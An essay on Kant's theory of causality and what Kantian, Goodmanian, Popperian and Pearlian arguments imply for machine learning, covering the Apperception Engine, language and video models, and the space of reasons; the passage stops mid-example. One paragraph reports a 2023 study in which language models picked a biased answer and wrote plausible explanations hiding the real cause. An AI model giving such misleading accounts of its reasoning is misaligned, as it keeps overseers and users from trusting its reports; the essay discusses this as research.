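In the *Prolegomena*, Kant gives an example of what he thought repeated cases lack. He calls "If the sun shines on the stone, it becomes warm" a *judgment of perception*. It connects two perceptions that have usually occurred together, but it contains no necessity, however many people have made the same observation. "The sun warms the stone" is a *judgment of experience*. It adds the concept of cause and makes a claim about the sun and the stone that is supposed to hold for everyone, at all times.

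According to Kant, logic supplies the form of the judgment, "if this, then that". Perception shows us that one thing regularly follows another, which gives us an occasion to use this form. The regularity becomes a law when we treat the first thing as the cause of the second.

Kant's term "judgment of perception" is awkward here, because "sun" and "stone" already refer to objects, and the judgment therefore seems to be about more than the speaker's own perceptions. His other examples, that the room feels warm or that sugar tastes sweet, are more clearly subjective, but he admits in a footnote that they could never become judgments of experience, because they concern only feelings.

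In another footnote, Kant raises a harder problem. He has often said that experience can't teach us that anything is necessary, yet he now says that judgments of experience contain necessity. His answer is that experience teaches us only that the warmth always follows the sunlight. We add the idea that it follows *necessarily*, and our perceptions become experience in his sense only when we do.

We can find out which regularities are causal by intervening, as with the barometer and the storm. For instance, we can shade the stone. Kant's concept of cause does not identify these regularities, but it is supposed to explain why we run such tests and what we are claiming when a regularity passes one.

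### The house and the ship

In the *Second Analogy*, a section of the *Critique*, Kant argues that we can't do without this concept. His argument concerns how anyone can tell that something has happened.

Suppose I look at a house from the roof down to the basement. I see the roof before the basement, but both were there the whole time, and I could just as well have started at the bottom. Then I watch a ship drift downstream. I see it higher up the river and then lower down, and I couldn't have seen this event in the reverse order. (Ships can also travel upstream, but that would be a different event.) My perceptions follow one another in both cases, but their order matches an order of events only in the case of the ship.

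I can't learn this from the perceptions alone, because they come one after another in both cases. Nor can I check them against time itself, since we never perceive time apart from the things that happen in it. Film has the same limitation. If a camera tilts down the front of a house, the frames show the roof and then the basement. Time stamps record when the camera took each frame, but not whether the house changed or the camera moved.

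Kant concludes that we can take our perceptions to be of an event only if we think that a rule fixes their order. The earlier situation must contain something from which the later state always and necessarily follows. The ship's first position need not cause the second, since the cause may be the current. Such a rule is still causal, so every event that we can experience must have a cause.

If Kant's argument works, Hume has the order backwards. Hume thought that we form the idea of a cause after observing many similar sequences of events. Kant replies that a learner without the concept of cause would have only sequences of its own perceptions to compare, not sequences of events. He says we can get a clear concept of cause out of experience because we have already put that concept into experience.

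Kant also considers causes that occur at the same time as their effects, such as a hot stove that warms a room. A lead ball resting on a cushion and the hollow beneath it are simultaneous, so the order of perceptions can't show which is the cause. But placing the ball on a smooth cushion produces a hollow, while a hollow already in the cushion doesn't produce a lead ball. This test is close to the modern idea of an intervention, and it requires more than noticing that balls and hollows occur together.

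### Did Kant secure any particular laws?

"Every event has some cause" is a much weaker statement than "sunlight always warms stones". According to De Pierris and Friedman, most English-language commentators in the twentieth century thought that the Second Analogy establishes only the general principle. On this reading, we find particular laws only by induction, and Kant's view of them is basically the same as Hume's.

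De Pierris and Friedman disagree. They point out that in the Second Analogy Kant repeatedly says that an event follows from what came before according to a rule that holds always and necessarily, and they take this rule to be a particular law. They admit that Kant does not think we can deduce such laws from the general principle. In their view, a law we learn partly from experience becomes necessary through its relation to principles we do not learn from experience.

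The main example is Newton's law of gravitation, which Kant discusses at length. Jupiter is about 5.20 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, and takes about 11.86 years to orbit it. The cube of 5.20 is 140.6 and the square of 11.86 is 140.7. The astronomer Johannes Kepler discovered this pattern, which also holds for the other planets. If we measure a planet's distance *r* in multiples of the Earth's distance from the sun and its period *T* in years, then *T*² = *r*³. For Kant, this is so far only a rule about how things appear.

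The next step uses the law of inertia, by which a planet left to itself would move in a straight line. Something must therefore be accelerating it towards the sun. For a circular orbit this acceleration is proportional to *r*/*T*², and replacing *T*² with *r*³ gives 1/*r*². Jupiter's acceleration is therefore about 1/27 of the Earth's. Newton then applied the principle that action and reaction are equal and extended the result to all matter, so that Jupiter also attracts the sun and Saturn. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accepted the inverse-square rule for the orbits but rejected this extension. Kant thought he could prove the laws of motion a priori, and also that every part of matter must attract every other. If he was right, the law of gravitation is more than a summary of the orbits, although nobody could have found it without observing them.

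The two readings have different consequences for a machine that learns laws from data. Suppose a program finds the inverse-square formula in a table of planetary positions. On the majority reading, its law has the same standing as a physicist's, because both have only comparative universality, though the program may still need some way to tell a change in the world from a change in its own viewpoint. On De Pierris and Friedman's reading, the formula alone would correspond to Kepler's rule. To have a law in Kant's sense, the program would also have to connect the formula with principles that hold for any possible experience of nature. A programmer could build in the equality of action and reaction, but the program would then have the principle's content without the guarantee that Kant claimed for it.

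I think De Pierris and Friedman are right about what Kant wanted to show, since he does call particular laws necessary. I am less sure that his argument shows it. Even if every event follows from some rule, the rule might be so specific that it applies only once, and no learner could discover it from repeated cases. Kant worried about something similar in his later *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), where he says we have to presuppose that nature's particular laws form a system we can grasp.

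### Objections and replies

P. F. Strawson, in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), called the argument of the Second Analogy "a *non sequitur* of numbing grossness". If the ship moved downstream and nothing delayed my view of it, I must have seen the higher position first. This necessity applies to my perceptions and depends on the ship having moved as it did. Kant seems to infer from this that the ship itself *had* to move downstream. Similarly, if a dealer turns over an ace and then a king, I must see the ace first, but it doesn't follow that the king had to come after the ace.

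Kant's defenders reply that he can't be using the fixed order of my perceptions as evidence for the order of events, because he says himself that we have to derive the order of our perceptions from the order of events. He is asking what entitles me to think that there was an event at all. To know that the dealer turned over the ace first, and that I didn't just glance from one exposed card to another, I have to assume that cards stay where people put them and that their faces don't change when I look away.

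This reply makes it plausible that anyone who can recognise events must rely on some causal regularities. But Kant needed the stronger conclusion that every event has a cause from which it necessarily follows. No regularity about cards makes a king follow an ace, and I can know that the king came second without believing that anything determined it.

A Humean can also say that we never needed necessity. An engineer who expects steel to behave as it has in every test so far will make the same predictions whether or not she believes that it *must* behave that way.

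Kantians answer that the Humean takes the order of events for granted. De Pierris and Friedman regard this as the deepest difference between the two philosophers. Hume starts from impressions that arrive in a certain order, but Kant thinks we can't learn anything about objects from that order alone. We can't count how often warmth follows sunlight until we can tell a stone that gets warmer from a hand that moves from a cold stone to a warm one.

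But a Humean may be able to explain how we learn to tell them apart. When I look back up at the house, the roof reappears, but when I look back up the river, the ship is no longer there. After enough such experience, a learner could come to expect some views to return and others not to. A Kantian will object that the learner is already using rules about how its perceptions depend on its own movements and on the objects around it. That seems correct, but it isn't obvious why those rules have to be more than well-tested expectations.

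Barry Stroud raised a related doubt in 1968. He said that arguments of this type show at most that we have to *believe* certain things, not that those things are true. Kant's answer depends on his view that causal laws apply only to things as we can experience them, and that we know nothing about things as they are in themselves. If our concepts give experience its order, then what we must think about objects of experience is also true of them. But many philosophers who like the argument about the house and the ship do not want to accept this view.

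The history of science raises a different problem for Kant. He thought we know a priori that Euclid's geometry describes the space we experience. Mathematicians developed consistent alternatives in the nineteenth century, and Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) describes gravity with a non-Euclidean geometry. In 1919, astronomers measured how far starlight bends as it passes the sun, and their results favoured Einstein's prediction of about 1.75 seconds of arc over the Newtonian prediction of half that. Kant also claimed to prove a priori that the total quantity of matter never changes. If that quantity is mass, as it was in Newton's physics, the sun is a counterexample, because it converts about four million tonnes of mass into radiation every second.

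Quantum mechanics seems to threaten even the general principle. One of two identical radium atoms may decay today and the other in a thousand years, and on the standard interpretation nothing in their earlier states explains the difference. Some other interpretations restore a hidden cause, so physics has not refuted Kant's principle. But physicists record decays every day while leaving open whether they have a determining cause, which makes it hard to maintain that we could not experience an event without one.

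The best-known Kantian response is to give up the claim that a priori principles are permanent. Hans Reichenbach argued in 1920 that Kant had combined two ideas, that such principles hold for all time and that they make a certain kind of knowledge possible. He thought relativity refuted only the first. Friedman later developed this into the view that each major physical theory has its own a priori part. Newton needed the law of inertia to calculate a force from an orbit, so without that law the orbits could not have been evidence for his law of gravitation. Einstein's theory replaced Newton's a priori framework with another.

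This version fits the history much better, but it abandons strict universality, since a principle that scientists may one day replace allows possible exceptions. It also weakens the contrast with machines. Kant's original argument would rule out any learner that got all its principles from experience. The revised one requires only that a learner have some framework before its data can count as evidence, and experience may then lead the learner to replace that framework with a better one.

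## What Kantian philosophers find missing in learning machines

Kantian critics of learning machines make three claims that are easy to confuse. The nativist claim is that a learner needs concepts such as time, space and causality built in before it receives any data. The structural claim is that a learner must unify its representations into one account of objects, whether by design or through training. The normative claim is that a thinker must be able to treat its judgments as correct or incorrect and take responsibility for them. A machine might meet one of these requirements but not the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

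### Inborn is not the same as a priori

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that engineers should build machines that grasp time, space and causality from the start. One of their examples was whether George Washington owned a computer. A system has to place his lifetime and the invention of the computer on a single timeline to answer this properly. Language models now answer such questions easily, though nobody built a separate timeline into them. They may still lack a general grasp of time, but the example no longer supports the claim that machines need such concepts built in.

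This claim is not Kant's, whatever its merits as engineering advice, because "inborn" describes when a learner gets something, not whether its justification depends on experience. An engineer could build a false rule into a program, such as that heavier objects fall faster, and the rule would still be inborn. Conversely, most people who know that there is no largest prime number learned the proof at school, though the proof does not rest on any observation.

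Kant rejected inborn concepts. In a 1790 reply to the critic Johann August Eberhard, he wrote that the mind acquires all its representations, including space and the categories (his term for basic concepts such as cause), and that only the ground for acquiring them is inborn. In the *Critique* he also considers whether a creator planted the categories in us and made nature agree with them. He objects that we could then say only that we are made in such a way that we can't help connecting causes with effects, which is just what a sceptic wants. The same objection applies to a machine whose designers have installed a concept of cause.

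### The Apperception Engine

The structural claim is closer to Kant's text. Kant used the word "apperception" for the unity by which many representations belong to one thinker who can judge with them. In *Making sense of sensory input*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) note that to apperceive something can mean to be self-consciously aware of it or to fit it into a larger, coherent body of ideas. They set the first sense aside and built a computer program, the Apperception Engine, around the second.

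Kantian philosophers complained that a neural network can label pictures of cats and dogs very accurately without connecting the labels to anything else. It does not represent cats and dogs as lasting physical objects, or rule out that one animal could be both. This was a fair criticism of image classifiers in 2019, but it is less clearly true of language models, which can at least state such connections and draw conclusions from them.

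Evans (2022), in *The Apperception Engine*, takes from Kant the idea that making sense of a stream of sensor readings means reinterpreting it as representing an external world, in which objects persist and their attributes change according to general laws. Predicting the next reading is only part of this. Evans reads Kant as asking what any physical system, human or not, must do to have experience. He admits that implementing Kant's theory as a program may distort it beyond recognition, and leaves readers to judge whether it has.

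The engine receives a sequence of readings and searches for a theory that explains it. A theory consists of a list of objects and concepts, some facts that hold at the start, rules, and constraints. A static rule derives further facts about the same moment, and a causal rule derives facts about the next. Running the rules from the starting facts generates a complete history, which has to include every reading the engine received. The theory must also meet four conditions of unity:

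- *Spatial unity*: at every moment, a chain of relations connects each object to every other.
- *Conceptual unity*: every concept appears in some constraint, for example that a sensor is either on or off but not both.
- *Static unity*: the facts that hold at any one moment satisfy all the constraints together.
- *Temporal unity*: causal rules lead from each moment to the next.

The last condition comes from Kant's argument about the ship, in which only a rule can fix the order of events. A list of successive states without such a rule would not meet the condition.

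Many theories usually pass, so the engine searches for the shortest. A theory's length is the number of starting facts plus the total number of conclusions and conditions in its rules.

Suppose there are two sensors, *a* and *b*, and the engine has to predict their readings at step 7:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | on | off | on | on | off | on | ? |
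| *b* | on | on | off | on | on | off | ? |

One theory treats each sensor as a machine that cycles through three hidden states. The sensor is on in the first two states and off in the third. Sensor *a* starts in the second state and *b* in the first. The theory needs four starting facts, two for the states and two to link the sensors as spatial unity requires. It also needs six rules with one condition each, three to move between states and three to turn a state into a reading. Counting each fact as 1 and each rule as 2, the theory's size is 4 + 6 × 2 = 16.

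Another theory adds an unseen third object, *c*, which starts as "off", and arranges the three in a ring. At each step, *a* passes its value to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. This theory needs six starting facts (three values and three links) but only two rules, one for passing on "on" and one for passing on "off", each with two conditions. The total is 6 + 2 × 3 = 12, so the engine would choose this theory over the other.

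Both theories predict that the two sensors will be on at step 7, and they agree about every later reading, but they disagree about interventions. If somebody forced *a* off at step 7, the ring theory predicts that *b* would go off at step 8, while the other predicts that it would stay on. The readings don't favour either answer, and the engine picks the ring theory only because its description is shorter.

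### What the engine could do

Evans and colleagues tested the engine on five kinds of puzzle. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about every hidden sensor.

| Puzzle | Tasks | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule | 256 | 97.3% |
| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73.3% |
| Letter sequences from intelligence tests | 30 | 76.7% |
| Combining light and touch sensors | 20 | 85.0% |
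| Moving objects that hide one another | 20 | 90.0% |

In the first kind of puzzle, the engine received readings from eleven cells but no information about which cells were neighbours. For one well-known rule, which takes eight instructions to write out in full, it inferred an arrangement of the cells and found two causal rules that produced the same results.

The researchers also tried two neural networks, a simple feed-forward one and a recurrent one designed for sequences, and both did much worse. But each network could train only on the single short sequence it had to continue, and the input in these puzzles averaged less than 300 bits. Evans and colleagues attribute the weak results to this shortage of data. They also withheld a network design that would have helped with the rows of cells, because it would have revealed which cells were close together. The comparison supports the view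 that built-in structure helps when data are scarce, but it leaves open whether a network with plenty of data could learn the same structure.

It is harder to say how much Kant's ideas contributed to the engine's success. When the researchers removed conceptual unity, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 5.3% on the rows of cells and to zero on the music. This drop is weaker support for Kant than it appears, because it comes from a technical feature of the engine's language. A fact stays true from one step to the next unless something excludes it, so without constraints, a sensor that has been on at one step and off at another counts as both from then on. Removing spatial unity lowered accuracy on the rows of cells only to 95.7% and did not change the music score. According to the paper's introduction, removing each of the four conditions hurts performance, but the published tests remove only these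 two.

A more serious difficulty, which the researchers prove as a theorem, is that every sequence has some theory that satisfies all four conditions. One such theory gives each object a separate hidden state for every time step, adds a rule leading from each state to the next, and connects everything to one extra object called the world. This theory is unified by the official definition, but it only stores the data. LOOK-UP, the imaginary program that stores observed falling distances in a table, could satisfy the conditions if it were written this way. The engine avoids such theories because it searches for simple ones, but a preference for simplicity is different from Kantian unity.

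Theories that meet the conditions can also be wrong. The engine failed on 7 of the 256 rows of cells, and each time it had found a unified theory that fitted all the readings but made a false prediction. A Kantian can accept this because, on Evans's reading, experience in Kant's sense purports to represent the world accurately but may fail to. Unity is therefore not sufficient for understanding, even if it is necessary, since a learner can have a coherent but false account of the world.

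### What people supplied, and how far the method scaled

The 2019 engine depended on a good deal of prior human work. Researchers had to convert the raw signal into discrete readings, list the sensors and specify which readings exclude each other. Without those exclusions, the engine could "explain" a flashing light by treating it as permanently both on and off. The researchers also gave it the order of the alphabet for the letter puzzles and the order of the notes for the tunes. They designed the language of rules too, which assumes that nothing happens by chance and that every reading is accurate.

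Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2022), in *Making Sense of Raw Input*, removed part of this help by adding a neural network that turns images into symbols. In one test, the engine continued sequences of ambiguous handwritten digits. A network already trained on digits listed every digit it gave a probability above 0.1, and the engine chose among these by looking for a simple theory of the whole sequence. People do something similar when they read a badly written telephone number.

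Another test used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The system received a series of noisy black-and-white images, 20 pixels by 20, and the player's moves. It had to learn to recognise the objects and find the rules of the game at the same time. From one run of 17 steps, it found rules that are provably correct for a Sokoban grid of any size. Exactness matters for planning because a model that is right 99% of the time at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error.

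Even here, the researchers divided the image into a grid in advance. The number of possible theories also grows so fast with the number of objects and concepts that Evans and colleagues called scaling an open research problem. Later work moved to 400-pixel images, which are still very far from the text and video that developers use to train current models. The engine remains unproven as a general method of learning, but it helps with the philosophical question by making the structural claim exact enough to test.

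### Kantian readings of language and video models

Some philosophers think language models achieve a kind of unity, though nobody designed them to satisfy Kant's conditions. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (2025), M. Beatrice Fazi argues that a model combines its representations into "a world", though not *the* world. The model has no direct access to the things words refer to. Each word's place in the model depends on its relations to other words, and these relations form a coherent whole. On her reading, Kant's thinking subject is a formal condition of knowledge rather than a particular person, so it need not be human. She departs from Kant in holding that the unity in a language model belongs to a structure rather than a self.

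Fazi reserves judgment on whether language models understand, and she does not equate Kant's categories with computations. In her view, invented facts, which AI researchers call hallucinations, are errors only for us. When a model cites a book that does not exist, it has still continued the text in a way that coheres with its own representations.

The media theorist Shane Denson, to whom Fazi is replying, draws the opposite conclusion from the same example. He follows the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can recognise something as language only if we can already understand part of it. Denson says that if we can identify a false citation as false, we must be treating the model's words as about the world we share with it. Fazi answers that people and machines share tokens, but not necessarily meanings. Her position preserves the structural unity of a language model but has a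 serious drawback. A system whose only standard is its own coherence could not be wrong about anything outside itself, whereas Kant wanted judgments to be about objects and so open to being proved false by them.

Video models raise the structural question more directly, because they have to represent objects that move and change. *Sora and V-JEPA Have Not Learned The Complete Real World Model* (Zhang, 2024) examines two early systems. OpenAI's Sora generated video from written descriptions, and Meta's V-JEPA learned how patches of video relate to one another across space and time. Zhang says a coherent world model needs representations of separate objects, the Kantian categories, and an a priori "law of change" that governs how things move and change. She finds that Sora lacked both the law and the categories, and V-JEPA had learned part of the law but not the categories.

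OpenAI acknowledged that Sora was poor at complex physical interactions and at cause and effect. Zhang goes further and claims that no amount of additional training could fix these faults, but she bases this claim on conceptual analysis, not on an experiment with larger models. The claim is also hard to reconcile with her verdict on V-JEPA. If a network learned part of the law of change from two million video clips, more or different training might teach it the rest, and it is unclear in what sense the law is a priori.

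One answer, which Zhang takes from Kant scholars, is that sensory input may *occasion* the acquisition of a category without supplying its content. A network could then acquire the concept of a lasting object during training, with the data triggering the acquisition and the network's own organisation supplying the content. This fits Kant's reply to Eberhard better than building the concept in does. As a rough test, researchers could train the same network on video in which things vanish and reappear at random. If it still organised what it received into lasting objects, its design would be contributing the concept. A network trained by prediction would more likely adapt to the random world, which would suggest that in ordinary video the concept comes from the data.

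Loose comparisons between Kant's account of the mind and AI systems prove little. Sensation can be matched with a network's input layer, imagination with its middle layers and understanding with its output, but a similar match could be made for many other systems that take in and process information. Zhang refers to four categories, but Kant listed twelve under four headings. She also uses "quantity" to explain why we see one vase or two faces in a familiar illusion, but that explanation needs nothing specifically Kantian. Evans and colleagues stretch the term "spatial unity", which they take to require only that some chain of relations, spatial or not, connects the objects. A likeness becomes informative when removing the supposedly Kantian part causes a failure that Kant's theory would lead us to expect, and the engine's own tests gave mixed results on this.

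If training can produce the required structure, the structural claim describes what a successful learner must achieve and is no objection to learning from data. Researchers can then look for that structure inside trained networks, as they have with networks trained on planetary orbits. An empiricist could accept this and still call the structure one more useful habit.

### The space of reasons

The normative claim is harder to turn into a search for structure. Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher, argued in 1956 that when we call a person's inner state knowledge, we place it in what he called the space of reasons, where people justify what they say, rather than just describing it.

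Sellars illustrates this with John, who sells neckties. When the shop installs electric lighting, John tells a friend that a tie is green. The friend takes it outside, and in daylight they both see that it is blue. After a few such mistakes, John learns to say, indoors, that the tie *looks* green. Unlike a colour sensor, even one that gives the right answer as often as he does, John now knows under what conditions his reports are reliable, and he can withhold a claim when those conditions are absent.

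Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's view, compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but a person who calls something red commits herself to its being coloured and not green, and others can ask what entitles her to the claim. Brandom calls this the game of giving and asking for reasons. John McDowell adds that experience itself must already involve concepts if it is to give us reasons. A blow on the head may cause a belief and excuse the person who has it, but it does not justify the belief.

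The Apperception Engine captures a small part of this, namely some of the logical relations between claims. Evans and colleagues use the phrase "space of reasons" for what its conceptual constraints provide, because "on" rules out "off" much as "red" rules out "green". But nothing in the engine corresponds to making a claim. It cannot defend a theory against a challenge, or treat a false prediction as a reason to revise one.

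None of these philosophers thinks babies are born in the space of reasons. McDowell says we enter it through upbringing. Adults correct a child's mistakes until the child can recognise and correct them alone. Acquiring its abilities in training therefore does not disqualify a machine.

### Whether training supplies the missing standards

An obvious reply to the normative claim is that training itself sets standards of correctness. The loss function scores some outputs as better than others, whatever anyone later thinks of them. This is also a problem for Fazi's view that a model's mistakes exist only for its readers.

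The standard in pretraining, however, is agreement with the text. The loss is lowest when a model matches the frequencies in its training text, so a model that always gave the truth a higher probability than a popular myth would have a higher loss wherever most texts repeat the myth. Later training can bring the standard closer to truth. For example, when an automatic check rewards only correct solutions to mathematical problems, errors go unrewarded even if they are common.

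A Kantian will say that a standard can apply to something that does not recognise it. Birds eat the moths that stand out against tree bark, which improves the species' camouflage over many generations, but no moth treats its colouring as a mistake. Similarly, training makes a network less likely to repeat an error, but that alone does not mean the network judges that it was wrong. The training loss also usually plays no part once the model is in use.

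Models' behavior in use is better evidence. Reasoning models often check a step, reject it and try another. When a user objects to an answer, a language model can defend or withdraw it and give reasons. The parrot can do none of this. If Brandom's game consists of such moves, it is hard to deny that language models play it to some extent.

The reasons a language model gives for an answer may not be the ones that produced it. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for a new question, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. People also give false explanations for their choices. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings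 and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They attributed their choice to the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position had affected it. If giving false explanations excluded a speaker from the space of reasons, it would exclude most of us some of the time.

Lasting responsibility is a better candidate for what is missing. A person who makes a claim on Monday can be held to it on Friday, and she owes an explanation if she has changed her mind. A model that begins each conversation afresh has no access to the answers it gave somebody else an hour earlier. If engineers add a memory, the model may detect that two of its answers conflict. Whether it would be treating both answers as *its own* is a question about apperception in the sense of self-conscious awareness. Evans and colleagues set this sense of apperception aside, and Fazi denies that language models need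 it.

Kantians disagree about what answering for a judgment requires. If it requires only the abilities to detect conflicts, give grounds that actually guide the answer, and revise the answer when those grounds fail, further training might produce all of them. Brandom thinks that commitments also depend on a community whose members keep track of what each of them has said and hold one another to it. On that view, a machine's standing would depend partly on whether people treated it as a participant, so greater accuracy alone would not be enough.

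## Why data alone may not settle which explanation is right

Someone who understands why winters are cold can explain the cause and work out how the seasons would differ if the Earth's axis were upright. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that understanding consists in having explanations like this, and that piling up observations doesn't produce them. Their argument relies on the fact that the same data can fit rival explanations, and doesn't need Kant's categories. Nelson Goodman made this point about the words we use to describe our data, Karl Popper about the origin of theories, and Judea Pearl about causes.

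### Goodman's emeralds

Goodman, an American philosopher, agreed with Hume that past events put no logical restriction on future ones. But in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of his 1955 book, he objected to Hume's claim that regularities lead us to form expectations, because only some of them do. During a lecture, every word the audience has heard so far came before the last sentence, but nobody expects this to be true of every word still to come.

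The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* gives a similar example. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that supports the claim that all copper does, but if one man in a room is a third son, that doesn't support the claim that every man in the room is. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so the form can't be what makes the first one good.

Goodman's riddle makes the difficulty sharper. Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined so far is green, and pick a future date, say 1 January 2050. Something is *grue* if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald in our records is both green and grue, so the records support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if somebody first digs up an emerald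 in 2051, the first claim implies that it will be green and the second that it will be blue.

Applying Bayes's theorem doesn't change the relative probability of the two hypotheses, because both give every observation so far a probability of 1. A learner who starts out thinking that "green" is a thousand times as probable as "grue" will still think so after a million emeralds, and one who starts out undecided will stay undecided until 2050.

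Goodman defined a partner word, *bleen*, to answer the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition contains a date. Something is bleen if someone examines it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define our words. For them, something is green if someone examines it before 2050 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

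This causes trouble for learners that choose the simplest hypothesis. The Apperception Engine, for example, looks for the shortest theory, but which theory is shortest depends on the language we write it in. An essay in the journal Glass Bead uses this to argue against the view that general intelligence is simply data compression, an idea that goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction. Defenders of that view can reply that a fixed-length program can translate one programming language into another, so an odd choice of language can cause only a limited number of extra mistakes. But this only limits the total number of mistakes over the long run, and doesn't tell us what to expect of the next emerald.

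Goodman thought we prefer "green" because people have used it in many past predictions, which he called *entrenchment*. Many readers find this unsatisfying, since it seems to make good reasoning depend on an accident of linguistic history. But it is a rather favourable answer for language models, because they learn from text by people who have been making predictions about green things for centuries. They can pick up our entrenched words without anyone listing them, though they can also pick up bad ones, such as the old use of "fish" that included whales.

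### Every learner needs a bias

The riddle applies to every learner. Suppose, for example, that a rule assigns yes or no to each combination of three on–off switches. There are 8 combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. After we have seen the answers for six combinations, four rules still fit, and for each remaining combination two of them give yes and two give no. A learner that considers all the rules equally likely can only guess the remaining answers. The same is true with twenty switches, even if only one of the 1,048,576 combinations is unseen. A learner needs an inductive bias to do better than chance.

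Neural networks have such biases. Some are built in, such as pooling. Others come from ordinary training, which tends to fit smooth patterns before jagged ones (Rahaman et al., 2019). A network that received the date along with a picture of each emerald would therefore be unlikely to change its answer abruptly in 2050. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that deep learning can exploit many kinds of bias, and that in many practical settings these may be enough for good decisions. Researchers can also add biases deliberately. Goodman's argument therefore counts against any claim that a human or machine got a theory from the data alone, and is not an objection to networks in particular.

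A learner's bias can favor the wrong explanation. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. A learner that preferred smooth continuations of past data would have predicted that drivers would stay on the left, and it would have been wrong after decades of perfect success. Swedes got it right because they knew that people drove on the left because the law required it, and that the law was about to change.

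### Popper and Deutsch on where theories come from

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper argued that scientists guess at theories and then try to prove them wrong, rather than extracting them from data. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, however many white ones people have seen. A scientific theory therefore has to rule out some possible observations. Knowledge grows as tests eliminate bad guesses, a process Popper compared to evolution.

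The physicist David Deutsch thinks that a theory can be testable and still be a bad explanation. His example is the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld with Hades. If the facts had been different, a storyteller could have changed the god or the plot without making the story any worse. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for part of the year. Deutsch calls this explanation *hard to vary* because changing any of its details would spoil it. He also says it has *reach*, because it explains the seasons on Mars as well.

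In a 2012 essay on artificial intelligence, Deutsch argued that researchers would not build a machine that thinks as people do until they understood how people create new explanations. He did not believe that people create them by extrapolating from experience. For example, every one of the thousands of calendars he had seen showed a year beginning with "19", yet he was not surprised when the year began with "20".

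An inductivist can reply that Deutsch had also learned from experience how people count, and that this regularity was better tested than the one about "19". The reply seems right but incomplete. Extending the most obvious pattern fails in this example, and a learner with wider experience could have made the correct prediction. But that learner would still need some way to tell which of the two patterns to trust.

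*Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) applies Popper's and Deutsch's ideas to machine learning. Habaraduwa starts from Hume's problem of induction and argues that good theories can reach further beyond past observations than trained models can. Astronomers predict that the sun will die in billions of years, which no record of sunrises would suggest, and general relativity predicted black holes before anyone had observed one. Habaraduwa contrasts these predictions with networks whose performance collapsed after slight changes to medical images or to a computer game.

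Those failures date from 2017 and 2020 and involved particular systems, so they don't show that learning from data must fail in this way. Habaraduwa also treats two different complaints as one. The first is that a trained network gives us no explanation and is just one more thing to explain. The second is that the network itself has no explanation of its subject. The first could be true even if the second is false, just as a physicist has theories that nobody can read off her neurons.

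Habaraduwa's best example arguably also shows that fitting data can depend on already having a good theory. In 1801, Giuseppe Piazzi made 22 observations of the asteroid Ceres before it vanished in the sun's glare. Carl Friedrich Gauss adjusted six numbers until an orbit fitted the observations, and astronomers found Ceres again close to where he had predicted. Habaraduwa sees this as prediction without explanation, in contrast to Kepler's laws of planetary motion. But Gauss took the form of his equation from those laws. Countless other curves pass through Piazzi's points and then go elsewhere, and the fitting worked because Gauss already knew from a good theory which curves to consider.

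One could also describe training in Popper's terms. A network's random starting weights are a blind guess, and the data show how wrong it is. A follower of Popper will object that training never rejects a guess but only adjusts it. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels almost perfectly. A network that can fit any labels looks as easy to vary as the myth of Demeter. That is a fair description of a network before training, but once its weights are fixed, it makes definite predictions, some of which may turn out false. Some AI systems follow Popper's method more literally, by proposing many candidate proofs or programs and discarding those that fail an automatic check.

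Popper does not escape Goodman's riddle either. As the essay in Glass Bead points out, the riddle also affects the choice of which hypotheses to test. Until 2050, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" will survive the same tests. Deutsch has a better answer, since the grue hypothesis is easy to vary. Another date could replace 2050, or another colour could replace blue, and the hypothesis would work just as well. Chemists also know that emeralds are usually green because of traces of chromium, and their explanation does not depend on when someone examines the stone.

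This is a good reason to prefer "green", but it relies on earlier preferences. Somebody could invent a grue-like law for chromium, and we would reject it for the same kind of reason. A preference for explanations that are hard to vary is an inductive bias. It may be a very good one, and a machine might acquire it from scientific writing or from training that rewards it, but it does not come from observations of emeralds.

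### Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, gives an argument that is easier to check, because the two rival explanations make different predictions about an experiment that anyone could do. He arranges questions on a ladder with three rungs:

- *Observing*: how likely is a storm, given that the barometer is low?
- *Intervening*: how likely is a storm if I push the needle down?
- *Imagining otherwise*: would there have been a storm yesterday if the air pressure had stayed high?

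Suppose two lamps, *X* and *Y*, are each on half the time and are in the same state 80% of the time. Then both are on 40% of the time, both are off 40% of the time, only *X* is on 10% of the time, and only *Y* is on 10% of the time. *X* might control *Y* through an unreliable wire, or *Y* might control *X*.

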